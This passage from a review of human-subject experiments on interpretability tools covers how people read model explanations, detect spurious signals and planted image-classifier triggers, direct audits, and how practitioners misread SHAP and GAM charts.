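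Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. Their experiments give some support to the first two. The warning is a form of human guidance, and it worked because they knew in advance which apartments would cause trouble. The researchers also propose training a second model to spot such cases. This might catch the apartment with three bathrooms but wouldn't help much with the loan model, where the wrongly refused applicants may look ordinary.

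### Showing a model in stages

Progressive disclosure means hiding details until the user asks for them. Designers have used it in software menus since the early word processors. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed using it for explanations, after two studies of a program they called the E-meter.

The E-meter estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It used a linear model with a weight for each of 600 words. The model wasn't very accurate, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word to show how the model had counted it.

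In the first study, 74 people saw both versions demonstrated on filler text and expected the coloured one to be slightly more accurate. Then they used each version to write about an emotional experience of their own. Afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again, and they trusted the two versions about equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between versions.

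The colours exposed the program's mistakes. One person saw that it had marked "isolated" as unimportant, although feeling isolated was the most negative thought in the whole text. The gauge hid such errors. Of those who preferred it, 24% said this was because it took the context of their writing into account. They were wrong, because both versions ran the same model, which counted single words.

For the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed twelve students and analysed ten of the interviews. Several students were puzzled that the program counted "I" as slightly negative, though psychologists have linked frequent use of the word to low mood. Others expected the gauge to reflect the ratio of green to red words and were confused when it didn't. One of them worked out that a single strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

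Some of the students saw the colours only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student read the colours and tried to press the button again. When told there was nothing more to see, the student said "Damn it" and asked for bullet points. Based on this exchange, Springer and Whittaker proposed that each press should reveal more. The first would show a sentence about the method, the second the few words that mattered most, and later ones the remaining words and the source of the training data.

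The design is sensible, but Springer and Whittaker didn't test it against showing everything at once. They suggest that people may benefit from a simple first view that hides possible errors while they form a rough idea of how the system works. That may suit someone keeping a mood diary, but an auditor needs to find the errors, and she would see them only if she were already suspicious enough to keep asking for more detail.

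Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tested a staged explanation in *Incremental XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), but their stages depend on the type of case, not on the user's requests. Their model was a random forest that predicted house prices in King County, Washington. A random forest combines many decision trees and is too complicated to show directly, so they approximated it with linear formulas based on four facts about each house.

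The simplest explanation used one formula for every house, and the most detailed fitted a new formula around each one. Between these extremes, Bo and colleagues tried two separate formulas, one for houses under 2,500 square feet and one for larger houses. Their incremental version also distinguished smaller houses from larger ones, but it gave people a basic formula and then the changes needed for larger houses:

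$$\text{price} = \sum_r (w_r + \Delta_r)\, x_r$$

Here $x_r$ is a fact about the house, such as its floor area, and $w_r$ is the basic coefficient. The change $\Delta_r$ is zero for smaller houses. In their example, a thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. To give people fewer numbers to remember, training penalises the total size of the changes, much as it limits the active features in a sparse autoencoder.

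Bo and colleagues recruited 160 people and turned away another 336 who failed questions about how to read the formulas. Each participant learned one kind of explanation. For each of 30 houses, they estimated the price the model would predict, then saw the explanation and estimated it again.

When people could see the explanation for a house, their guesses of the model's price were off by an average of about $145,000 if they had the single formula and $66,000 if they didn't. When they had to guess before seeing it, based on what they had learned from earlier houses, the errors were about $270,000 and $173,000. The average house cost about $590,000, so even the better groups were far off.

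A new formula for each house helped people while they could see it, but they learned little from it that they could apply to larger houses. On those houses, people who had learned the incremental version or the two separate formulas did better by about $105,000. Those two explanations led to about the same understanding. People took about 47 seconds per estimate with the incremental version, compared with 56 with the separate formulas, but didn't recall its numbers significantly better.

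So the big improvement came from treating large houses separately, and presenting the difference as a change to a basic formula saved about nine seconds. Participants rated all four explanations as equally helpful, which is another reason not to rely on users' opinions. The experiment measured only how well people could predict the model, and a person who had learned the formulas perfectly could reproduce the model's mistakes without noticing them.

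### What people read into an explanation

A staged explanation always leaves something out, at least at first, and people may fill the gap themselves, as the E-meter's users did when they thought the gauge understood context. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens.

They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

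- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's result would change as two measurements varied
- a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would have given the patient a better result
- the complete model, which was either a decision tree or an equation with its coefficients

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the importance chart ranked the measurements but didn't show whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk, so the correct answer to the statement that raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk was "impossible to infer".

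When the explanation did contain the answer, 85% of people got it right with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. When it didn't, only 39% recognised this with the counterfactual, and the paper's regression implies roughly 20% to 27% for the others. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

People found the map and the importance chart easiest to understand, but they also tended to read too much into them. People who read too much into the importance chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The same was true of the complete model, which was hard to read.

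The questions may account for some of this. Each kind of explanation had its own pair of statements, so some of the differences between explanations may come from the statements. Many people also believe that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and participants could have answered from that belief without misreading the chart. Cheng and colleagues had hidden the names of some attributes to avoid this problem.

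But auditors have background beliefs too. The auditor with no suspicion saw postcode near the top of a list and assumed the model was responding reasonably to local default rates, a reason the list didn't contain. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations that cover what it leaves out. For the loan model, one sentence could warn that the ranking doesn't show how the model uses postcode. Their experiment didn't test whether people would heed such a warning.

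### From apartment prices to audits

Cheng, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and their colleagues assigned participants to groups at random, and the groups within each experiment used essentially the same model, so the display almost certainly caused the differences between them. But most participants were members of the public who had used a small model for only minutes. An expert might spend days or weeks on a large one, and two differences between these situations have opposite effects.

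The people who saw coefficients had a better view of their model than an auditor can get of a large one, because the coefficients were the complete and exact computation. The named features from a sparse autoencoder describe only part of a network, and only approximately. If people gain little from seeing exactly how a simple model works, they might gain even less from a partial, approximate account of a complicated one.

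On the other hand, small models are easy to work out from outside. Anyone who could change the number of bathrooms would soon discover that each one added $350,000, and a few more tries would reveal the rest of the two-input model. Nobody can try every application that a loan model might receive. Looking inside could therefore be much more useful in an audit than it was in these experiments, but experiments on larger models are needed to find out.

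The participants also didn't have to find the apartment that would expose the fault, because the researchers picked it, showed it to them and asked for a price. For an auditor who doesn't already suspect a fault, finding such a case among thousands of ordinary ones is the hardest part of the job.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a fault in their model by looking at its coefficients, which put a very high value on extra bathrooms whatever else the apartment had. They then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They note that this kind of detailed debugging would have been harder with a black-box model. The same coefficients distracted the participants, who were only trying to price the next apartment, not looking for a weakness in the model.

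## Experiments on people directing the search

In the apartment experiments, the researchers chose every case that participants looked at. Other experiments have let participants make some of these choices, for instance by pointing a model at part of a picture or deciding what to examine next.

### Pointing a classifier at part of a picture

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) uses CHM-Corr, a program that identifies birds. Given a new photo, CHM-Corr finds the 50 most similar photos in its training set. It then divides the new photo into a 7-by-7 grid, compares the squares with matching squares in those 50, and picks a species from the best matches. As an explanation, it displays five photos of that species with the matching squares marked. The program reaches its answer by comparing squares, so the explanation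 shows part of the real computation.

Everyone in the experiment saw this explanation. Some people also had an interactive version that let them choose which squares the program used. The program then repeated the comparison with only those squares and showed its new answer and matching photos. In one example, the program mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager, another red bird, when it used only squares showing the body. When the user added the beak, it got the answer right.

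The 18 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, had to say whether the program's original answer was correct. They made 1,400 decisions. The program had been right on half of the photos, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions judged correctly | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| When the program was right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
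| When the program was wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

The overall difference is under one percentage point, with a margin of error of at least five points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. But there was no sign of a benefit on wrong answers, where it would matter most, as people accepted about four in ten of them with either version.

People with the interactive version asked for about two new answers per photo on average, and they tended to trust an answer that stayed the same. When the program's original answer was wrong, they rejected it only 53% of the time if it stayed the same after their changes, 62% if it changed to another wrong answer, and still just 65% if it changed to the right species.

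Participants had some reason to look at whether the answer changed. The published averages imply that roughly three-quarters of right answers stayed the same after people's changes, compared with between 30% and 50% of wrong ones. But someone who accepted every answer that stayed the same and rejected all the others would have scored only about 64% to 73%, no better than the participants did.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Most of the birds were in the middle of the photo and easy to see, so the program was usually using the right part of the image already. The program also had weaknesses that no choice of squares could fix. A third possibility is that the participants knew more about machine learning than about birds, so they didn't know which parts of the bird, such as the beak, mattered.

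In the admissions experiment described earlier, letting people change the inputs did help. They had to answer questions about how the algorithm behaved, and they could often find the answer by trying different inputs. Nguyen's participants had to decide whether the program was right about a bird, which required knowing about birds as well as the program. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses postcodes is more like the people in the admissions experiment, so Nguyen's result is less discouraging for auditing than it first appears.

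### Knowing what to suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much a prior suspicion helps people detect a spurious signal. A spurious signal is something in the input that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. In their example, a hospital gives an engineer a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, but she doesn't know this. The researchers asked whether she could discover it from post hoc explanations, which are computed for a model after its training.

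They built models with this kind of fault on purpose. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and the others were grading arthritis and identifying dog breeds. For the hand X-rays, they added a signal to every training image in the "pre-puberty" class. The signal was a hospital tag in some models, a pattern of stripes in others, and a blurred background in the rest. To check that a model had really learned to use the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in some other class and counted how often the answer switched. If $j$ is the class that goes with the signal and $x'$ is the image $x$ with the signal added, the score is

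$$P\big(f(x') = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then tried three kinds of explanation, each of which requires the user to choose something:

- **Heat maps** are input attributions drawn over an image. The user chooses the image and the class to explain. The researchers tried four versions.
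- **TCAV** tests a concept. The user collects images that share it, and the method trains a probe to recognise it. It then measures whether moving the activations towards the concept would raise the model's score for a given class.
- **Influence functions** rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's answer on an image the user has chosen.

When the researchers supplied the right image or concept, all three methods could reveal a tag. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty models' heat maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On this scale, 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. The blur was much harder to detect, with heat maps scoring at most 0.21 on the hand X-rays and TCAV missing it even when the researchers tested for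 it.

Heat maps can also lead an engineer who suspects the tag to reject a sound model, because they highlighted the tag even when the model didn't use it. The maps of sound models had similarities to the same ideal map of 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and up to 0.81 on the dogs. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms.

To simulate an engineer who suspects nothing, the researchers used only images without the signal, or only ordinary medical concepts. They used TCAV to test six regions of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine, and the results for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions did no better unless the user happened to choose a tagged image. A common quality measure for influence functions, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the correct class, even improved when the model was faulty.

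The evidence on heat maps is less clear than the paper suggests. For three of the four versions, the faulty and sound models' maps of the same clean X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. That is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the fault may have changed the maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes up this possibility and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals after all. But the engineer has no sound model to compare hers with, and she can't tell from an odd-looking map of an untagged X-ray that tags are the problem.

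Someone without a hypothesis would want a method that proposes concepts itself. Adebayo and colleagues also considered one of these, which cuts images into segments and groups similar segments. In their trial, the segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. The method can't propose the tag as a concept if it doesn't separate the tag from the rest of the image.

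### Did the warning help people?

Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told a random half about possible spurious signals and didn't warn the others. Participants judged models that identified dog breeds, with one of the three kinds of explanation or with the predictions alone. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

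| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective for people who didn't know what to look for and that, even for people who did, only TCAV worked.

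The first conclusion is a little too strong. People who had not been warned rated the faulty model 3 if they had an explanation and 4 if they had only the predictions, and the researchers report significant effects. People with a heat map or TCAV also rated it lower than the sound model, so something in the explanations made them hesitate. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a person who gives that rating has not found the tag. Influential training images seem to have made people hesitate about every model, sound or faulty.

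The warning may instead have made people more suspicious of models in general without making them better at telling good models from bad. Among people with TCAV, it lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 and that of the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, however.

The tests without people give stronger evidence that prior knowledge matters, because the methods depend on it by design. TCAV, for instance, works only with concepts that someone has collected images of.

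### Pictures that reveal a planted trigger

An engineer who has no tagged X-rays can't make a heat map of one. Feature synthesis tries to avoid this problem by using the model itself to make new images. A program starts with an arbitrary picture and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's score for a chosen class. If the model has learned to associate forks with cicadas, a picture adjusted to get the highest possible cicada score should contain something like a fork.

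That example comes from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether such pictures help people find faults. The researchers took a network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes and trained it further to respond wrongly to twelve triggers. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face, pasted into the images. Four were styles applied to a whole image, such as a jaguar's coat or wood grain. The last four were ordinary objects that already appeared in some photos, and for these the researchers changed only the labels. They mislabeled about one in 1,500 training images for each object, which was enough to make the network misclassify 31% to 43% of test images containing it. The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time.

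The researchers first tested sixteen heat-map methods under favorable conditions, on images that already contained a patch. Most had trouble beating an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any information about the network. This may help explain the false alarms on the hospital tags. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that partly responds to edges will highlight it whether or not the model uses it.

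Then they tested nine ways of synthesising features, two of them new, with 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method got people to 50% on average. One of the most successful adjusts an image generator to make realistic-looking patches that fool the network. A new method called SNAFUE compares the network's activations for those patches with its activations for natural images, then shows people the natural images that match best and fool the network most effectively. People see ordinary photographs, but finding them requires access to the inside of the network. The group that saw pictures from all nine methods did best, but its lead could be due to chance. None of the methods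 worked for the style triggers.

In this experiment, pictures of units inside the network helped people less than pictures made for its output. The researchers synthesised the inner pictures for the ten units in the next-to-last layer that did most to raise the score for the wrong class. Casper and colleagues think that a trigger usually affects many units together, and that pictures of single units mostly show irrelevant things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to deal with effects spread across many units, but an auditor who browses thousands of their features could still see mostly irrelevant things.

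The participants had more guidance than an auditor who had no particular fault in mind would have. The researchers set the methods to investigate a particular wrong answer and, for triggers that worked on only one kind of photo, specified that kind. Without this information, someone would have had to make and examine pictures for all 1,000 classes. The participants also had a list of eight candidates that always included the right one. The planted faults were probably easier to find than natural ones, because the training used to plant them tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer.

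On the other hand, the participants couldn't test their guesses on the model. Someone with eight candidates and black-box access could paste each one into a few dozen photos and see which made the model classify them as cicadas. For most of the triggers, this would identify the right one almost at once, so choosing from a short list doesn't require looking inside the network. If synthesised pictures are useful, it is because they suggest a candidate that wasn't on anyone's list, and a multiple-choice test can't measure that. The experiment would be worth repeating with open-ended answers and permission to query the model.

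### Suggestions about where to look next

In a real audit, what someone examines next depends on what she has just found, and a tool could help by suggesting next steps. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of suggestion on people auditing an image generator, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Their tool, also called Vipera, uses only the generated pictures and not the generator's internals, so the results are evidence about how people direct a search, not about what they would gain from deeper access.

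A user of Vipera types a description, such as "a cinematic photo of a doctor", and receives a batch of images. Vipera then draws a tree of what the images contain, with the doctor on one branch and the office on another. If the user adds "gender" under "doctor", a language model labels every image and a small chart appears on the tree. Bob, a fictional auditor in the paper's example, discovers this way that all the doctors in his images are men. The tree gives him a structure, but he chooses the next step, so it is a form of orienting.

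Vipera also makes direct suggestions. It may show two images and propose a criterion based on a difference between them, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope. Or it may propose a new description, with "nurse" in place of "doctor", and copy the existing criteria across so the user can compare the two professions.

Huang and colleagues asked 20 students and 4 expert auditors to find out as much as they could about the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Everyone began with a version of the tool that had neither the tree nor the suggestions. Half then used a version with only the tree, and the other half used one with only the suggestions. Everyone finished with the full tool. They had 15 minutes with each version.

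People used more criteria with every guided version than with the plain one, and the most with the full tool. They also tried more descriptions when they had suggestions. But they bookmarked fewer findings:

| Version | Findings bookmarked per description | Criteria written by the AI | Descriptions written by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.2 | – | – |
| Tree only | 1.2 | – | – |
| Suggestions only | 0.9 | 87% | 62% |
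| Both | 0.8 | 78% | 51% |

The suggestions widened the search, but it's less clear that they improved it. Huang and colleagues think people spent time exploring that they would otherwise have spent recording what they saw. The order of the versions is a simpler explanation. Everyone audited the same generator three times, starting from the same description, so by the third session they had already noted the easiest findings, as some participants said. Practice could also explain some of the increase in criteria.

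Participants rated their own performance higher with the full tool than with the plain version. The published probability of a difference this large arising by chance, after correction for several comparisons, is 4%. That figure seems to come from a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test would double it to 8%. There is much stronger evidence that suggestions saved people mental effort. The tree did not save mental effort, and its users were divided. Some liked it as a checklist that drew their attention to details, while others felt pressured and restricted by it.

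Participants spread their effort in quite different ways. Most applied many criteria to a few descriptions, and nine of the 24 used fewer than two descriptions per session on average. Others kept revising the description to see how the images changed, and at least two of them were mainly trying to get a picture they liked. One participant switched to something else whenever he felt he had gone too far in one direction. Huang and colleagues propose that future tools could recognise these habits by checking whether a user keeps adding to the same branch of the tree or moves between branches. They don't report how often their own participants did each, so it is unclear from the study whether suggestions led people to new branches or kept them on familiar ones.

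There are some signs that suggestions can narrow a search. Several people found that the language model's ideas became repetitive. Participants also let it write most of their criteria, so it determined much of what they would measure. Many noticed that some image labels were wrong, but only about half tried to correct them, and many relied on the incorrect results.

One of the experts worked mainly by looking at the images. He thought that if he had started with suggestions, he would probably have relied on them and missed what he could see for himself. This fits the advice from the apartment experiments to ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model's. A feature browser could similarly let the auditor explore for a while before it recommends anything.

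### How many of the findings are real

Huang and colleagues could count bookmarks but couldn't count correct findings, because nobody has a complete list of the image generator's faults. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using invented data, so the researchers could tell which findings were correct. The experiment involved no AI model. People explored tables of numbers with a charting program and reported what they noticed, and over 60% of what they reported was false.

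Garg and Wang (2022) describe the experiment in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of lecture slides. One dataset, about sleep, had ten columns, such as hours of sleep and level of stress. Another, about shopping, had twelve. The researchers built in half as many real relationships as there were columns and filled in the rest at random. University students then explored the data freely and thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens and eye movements. One student wrote that people over 55 seemed to sleep less than younger people. The researchers turned each such remark into a precise claim they could check against the process that generated the data.

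Students reported between five and six findings each, on average. Judging from the recordings, each also made about 22 other comparisons without reporting them, probably because nothing looked interesting. A person who makes 27 comparisons and reports the most striking five or six will tend to pick out flukes. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and it also causes the false alarms in the earlier calculation about 10,000 features.

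Garg and Wang also put false discoveries at nearly 75%. This is probably the share of false claims among those that reported a pattern, leaving out claims such as "hours of sleep does not vary based on fitness level". The students did better than random guessing, but not nearly well enough for anyone to act on their findings. Ten columns make 45 possible pairs, of which only five were related, so someone who picked pairs at random and announced a relationship each time would be wrong almost 90% of the time. A reviewer in the same slides is therefore unfair to call the students' results worse than tossing a coin. Students with a background in statistics or experience with charts were not noticeably more accurate.

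Zgraggen and colleagues then tried three ways of checking the findings with formal tests:

| How the researchers checked the findings | False share of the findings that passed |
|---|---|
| Tested them on the same data | 11% |
| Tested them on new data | 4.6% |
| Tested them on the same data, allowing for every comparison the student had made | 6% |

The target was the usual significance level of 5%. Testing on the same data missed it because the students had chosen their claims after seeing that data. The last method came close without any new data, but only because the researchers had detailed recordings of what each student had looked at. A feature browser could keep a similar record far more easily by logging every feature the auditor opened. The log wouldn't show which features she had seriously considered, but it could show that the striking feature in her report was one of 300 she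 had looked at.

Better charts may also help people avoid false discoveries. *Odds and insights*, a crowdsourced experiment, rewarded people for caution and tested different displays of the uncertainty in the data. Some displays led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction, though people still did worse than a standard statistical correction. But Koonchanok et al. (2023) warn that systems built for fast exploration can lead people to see insights in what may be noise, since each new way of slicing the data is another chance for a false pattern to appear. Vipera's suggestions led people to try more criteria in the same 15 minutes, so the warning applies to it too.

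It is unclear how well these figures apply to the inside of a model. About one in nine of the possible relationships in the sleep data was real, but the share of an autoencoder's features that point to a fault is probably far smaller. An auditor judging features by eye could therefore do even worse than the students. New data also can't show whether the model uses a feature, a question that didn't arise with the students' tables.

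But an auditor can experiment on a model, whereas the students had only a table and couldn't make people over 55 more stressed to see how they slept. She can change the postcode on an application, or suppress a feature and run the application again, and see whether the decision changes. She can also get new data quickly, by writing another hundred applications in an afternoon. The formal checks that cut the students' errors so sharply should therefore take her much less effort, provided that she writes down what she expects before she runs them.

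## How practitioners use interpretability tools

At work, people who use explanation tools choose their own questions and often have to explain the answers to others. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), based on interviews with 22 industry practitioners, describes people in different roles comparing their ideas of how a model works, partly to build trust within the organisation. The data scientists in the *Gamut* study (2019) tailored explanations to each audience and often had to balance simplicity against completeness.

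LIME and SHAP are two popular input attribution tools that can work from inputs and outputs alone. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy, 12 of whom studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 had used tools of this kind. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review, reports that practitioners increasingly customise such explanations for their audience but still lack support for using the tools appropriately.

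Users can't tell an interviewer about misreadings they haven't noticed, so researchers have to find these by watching people work on a problem whose answer is known.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then presented six such problems to 11 people with machine-learning experience, recruited through a company mailing list.

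The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average. To imitate this, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be high earners.

Each participant got the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one of two tools. Six people were given a generalised additive model (GAM), which calculates a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a user can see the whole computation as a set of plots. Five were given SHAP, which the researchers applied to a large collection of decision trees. Both tools ranked the inputs by overall importance, plotted the effect of one input at a time and broke down individual predictions.

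| Problem | What the researchers asked about | People who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | Age and income | 4 |
| One type of employer under three names | Employer and income | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | Each column and income | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | Hours and income | 3 |
| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work today | 10 |
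| Too few examples to debug from | How to improve the model, given 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, but people still noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average. The last two questions almost revealed the problem. On the other four, people noticed the problem in 11 of 44 chances (25%), even though each question had directed them to the right column. They had no particular fault in mind, and many looked at the evidence without seeing anything wrong.

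One participant said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another gave the highest possible confidence ratings after a separate statistical test agreed with SHAP. But the test used the same altered ages, so the agreement was no reason for more confidence. The charts correctly showed what the model had learned, and these participants took that as evidence that the model had learned something sensible.

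Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, but two participants made little use of theirs. One complained that the tool provided no interpretation, and the other couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores. The second also noticed that the charts used different scales. Many others missed this and so misjudged how much each input mattered.

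The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, recruited through company mailing lists and social media. Respondents saw ready-made charts of the same models. For about half of the respondents, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds rated it ready. One person who saw a rearranged chart found it natural that education, full-time work and marriage should indicate a high income. Another, who saw a genuine chart, reasoned that widowed people would earn more because they inherit.

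Only 5.6% of people could accurately explain what the score on the chart of a single prediction meant, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other charts. About half didn't understand the scores at all, and many of them mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. This is a demanding test, since people can get useful information from a bar chart without being able to define its units. GAM users correctly answered more factual questions about their charts than SHAP users did, and with less mental effort. This favours models that people can see in full, although the two tools also drew their charts differently.

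People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and doubts about the model strong, but a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The spike in the late thirties worried one person with two months' experience, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags.

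Everyone in this study had a tool, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later tested this with 119 practitioners. People with static GAM or SHAP charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as people without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem and took more mental effort.

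The practitioners without a tool had more to work with than the people without interactive controls in the admissions experiment, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. In the admissions experiment, people learned more when they could change the inputs, but those who couldn't had only fixed examples to look at. The practitioners without a tool still had the data and the code, and may have analysed them more carefully because they couldn't get a quick answer from a chart. Similarly, an auditor who gets a ranking of the loan model's inputs might not write the paired applications she would have written without it.

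### Guidance for the person

If people misread the charts, better teaching might help. A tutorial guides the person, which is different from the guidance a person gives the tool by choosing a question or a concept.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, put more effort into the tutorial. Their tool explains a prediction by its weight of evidence, which measures how strongly some evidence $e$ favours a hypothesis $h$ over an alternative $h'$:

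$$\underbrace{\log \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h' \mid e)}}_{\text{odds after the evidence}} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(h)}{P(h')}}_{\text{odds before it}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}}_{\text{weight of evidence}}$$

If fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, finding a fever doubles the odds of flu, so the fever's weight of evidence is $\log 2$. The earlier calculation about 10,000 features used the same rule. The tool can also explain a choice among several answers in steps, such as first why a model favoured viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it chose flu.

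The researchers invited people by email and drew 10 participants at random from the 41 who completed a survey. All were practitioners with 1 to 20 years of experience. Participants first took a tutorial of about 40 minutes, which included a worked example and questions to check their understanding. They then used the tool on a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories based on 59 facts about each one.

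People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate and thoughtful answers, even if they had less experience with machine learning. One went back to the worked example to see how to approach the real questions. But the tutorial may not have caused the better answers, since careful people may have taken more time over everything and nobody did the task without the tutorial for comparison. Participants in the 2020 study also had a tutorial, a light printed overview, but few noticed the planted problems. The checking questions may explain the different results, but the tool and task also differed.

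Despite the tutorial, seven of the ten participants struggled with prior odds (the odds before seeing the evidence), and people spent about a third of their tutorial time on them. Most then ignored these odds or used them wrongly, yet they could still answer questions that depended on them, perhaps because the tool displayed them. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with a negative input value.

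The step-by-step explanations also led people to give more detailed answers, and seven of the ten answered accurately when asked why the model had ruled out particular categories. The format of the explanation may therefore have deepened their answers as much as the tutorial did.

The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt that teaching is enough. In an exploratory analysis, Kaur and colleagues found that people who understood their tool better still settled for plausible but wrong answers. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. A tutorial for the loan model might therefore help more if it showed a convincing but misleading chart rather than one that works.

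### Changing what the explanation points to

The participant who accepted the spike at 38 didn't test what the chart meant. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a quick way to run such tests. The paper doesn't state how the participants were recruited. Seven had never used activation steering. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and participants thought aloud as they worked.

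They examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A sparse autoencoder had split its activations into features, and for each picture the tool ranked them by

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and the derivative is the sensitivity of the model's output $y$ to it. Each feature came with a short label and a set of images that activated it strongly. Users could then move a slider $m$ between −1 and 1 to change the activation to $a_j(1+m)$. At −1 the feature was off, and at 1 it was twice as active.

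Participants investigated two faults. In one task, text printed over a picture made the model misidentify what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's answer towards a lower-status job, such as nurse instead of doctor. For each fault, participants first studied the ranking without the slider until they had an idea about the cause or got stuck.

At that stage, they could only look for connections between features and answers. Seven of the eight participants scanned the labels and example images for anything suspicious, and four of those also worked down from the top of the ranking. Once they had the slider, six stated a hypothesis and tested it. For example, one predicted that turning down a particular feature would change the model's answer to "CEO", and it did. The other two experimented without stating one. All eight corrected both mistakes, in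 about two attempts each on average.

Labarta and colleagues therefore suggest that steering can help people make discoveries without a hypothesis. But one of the two people who experimented this way corrected the text mistake on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or identifying the feature responsible. An auditor who did the same with the loan model would have turned one refusal into an approval without finding a cause to report.

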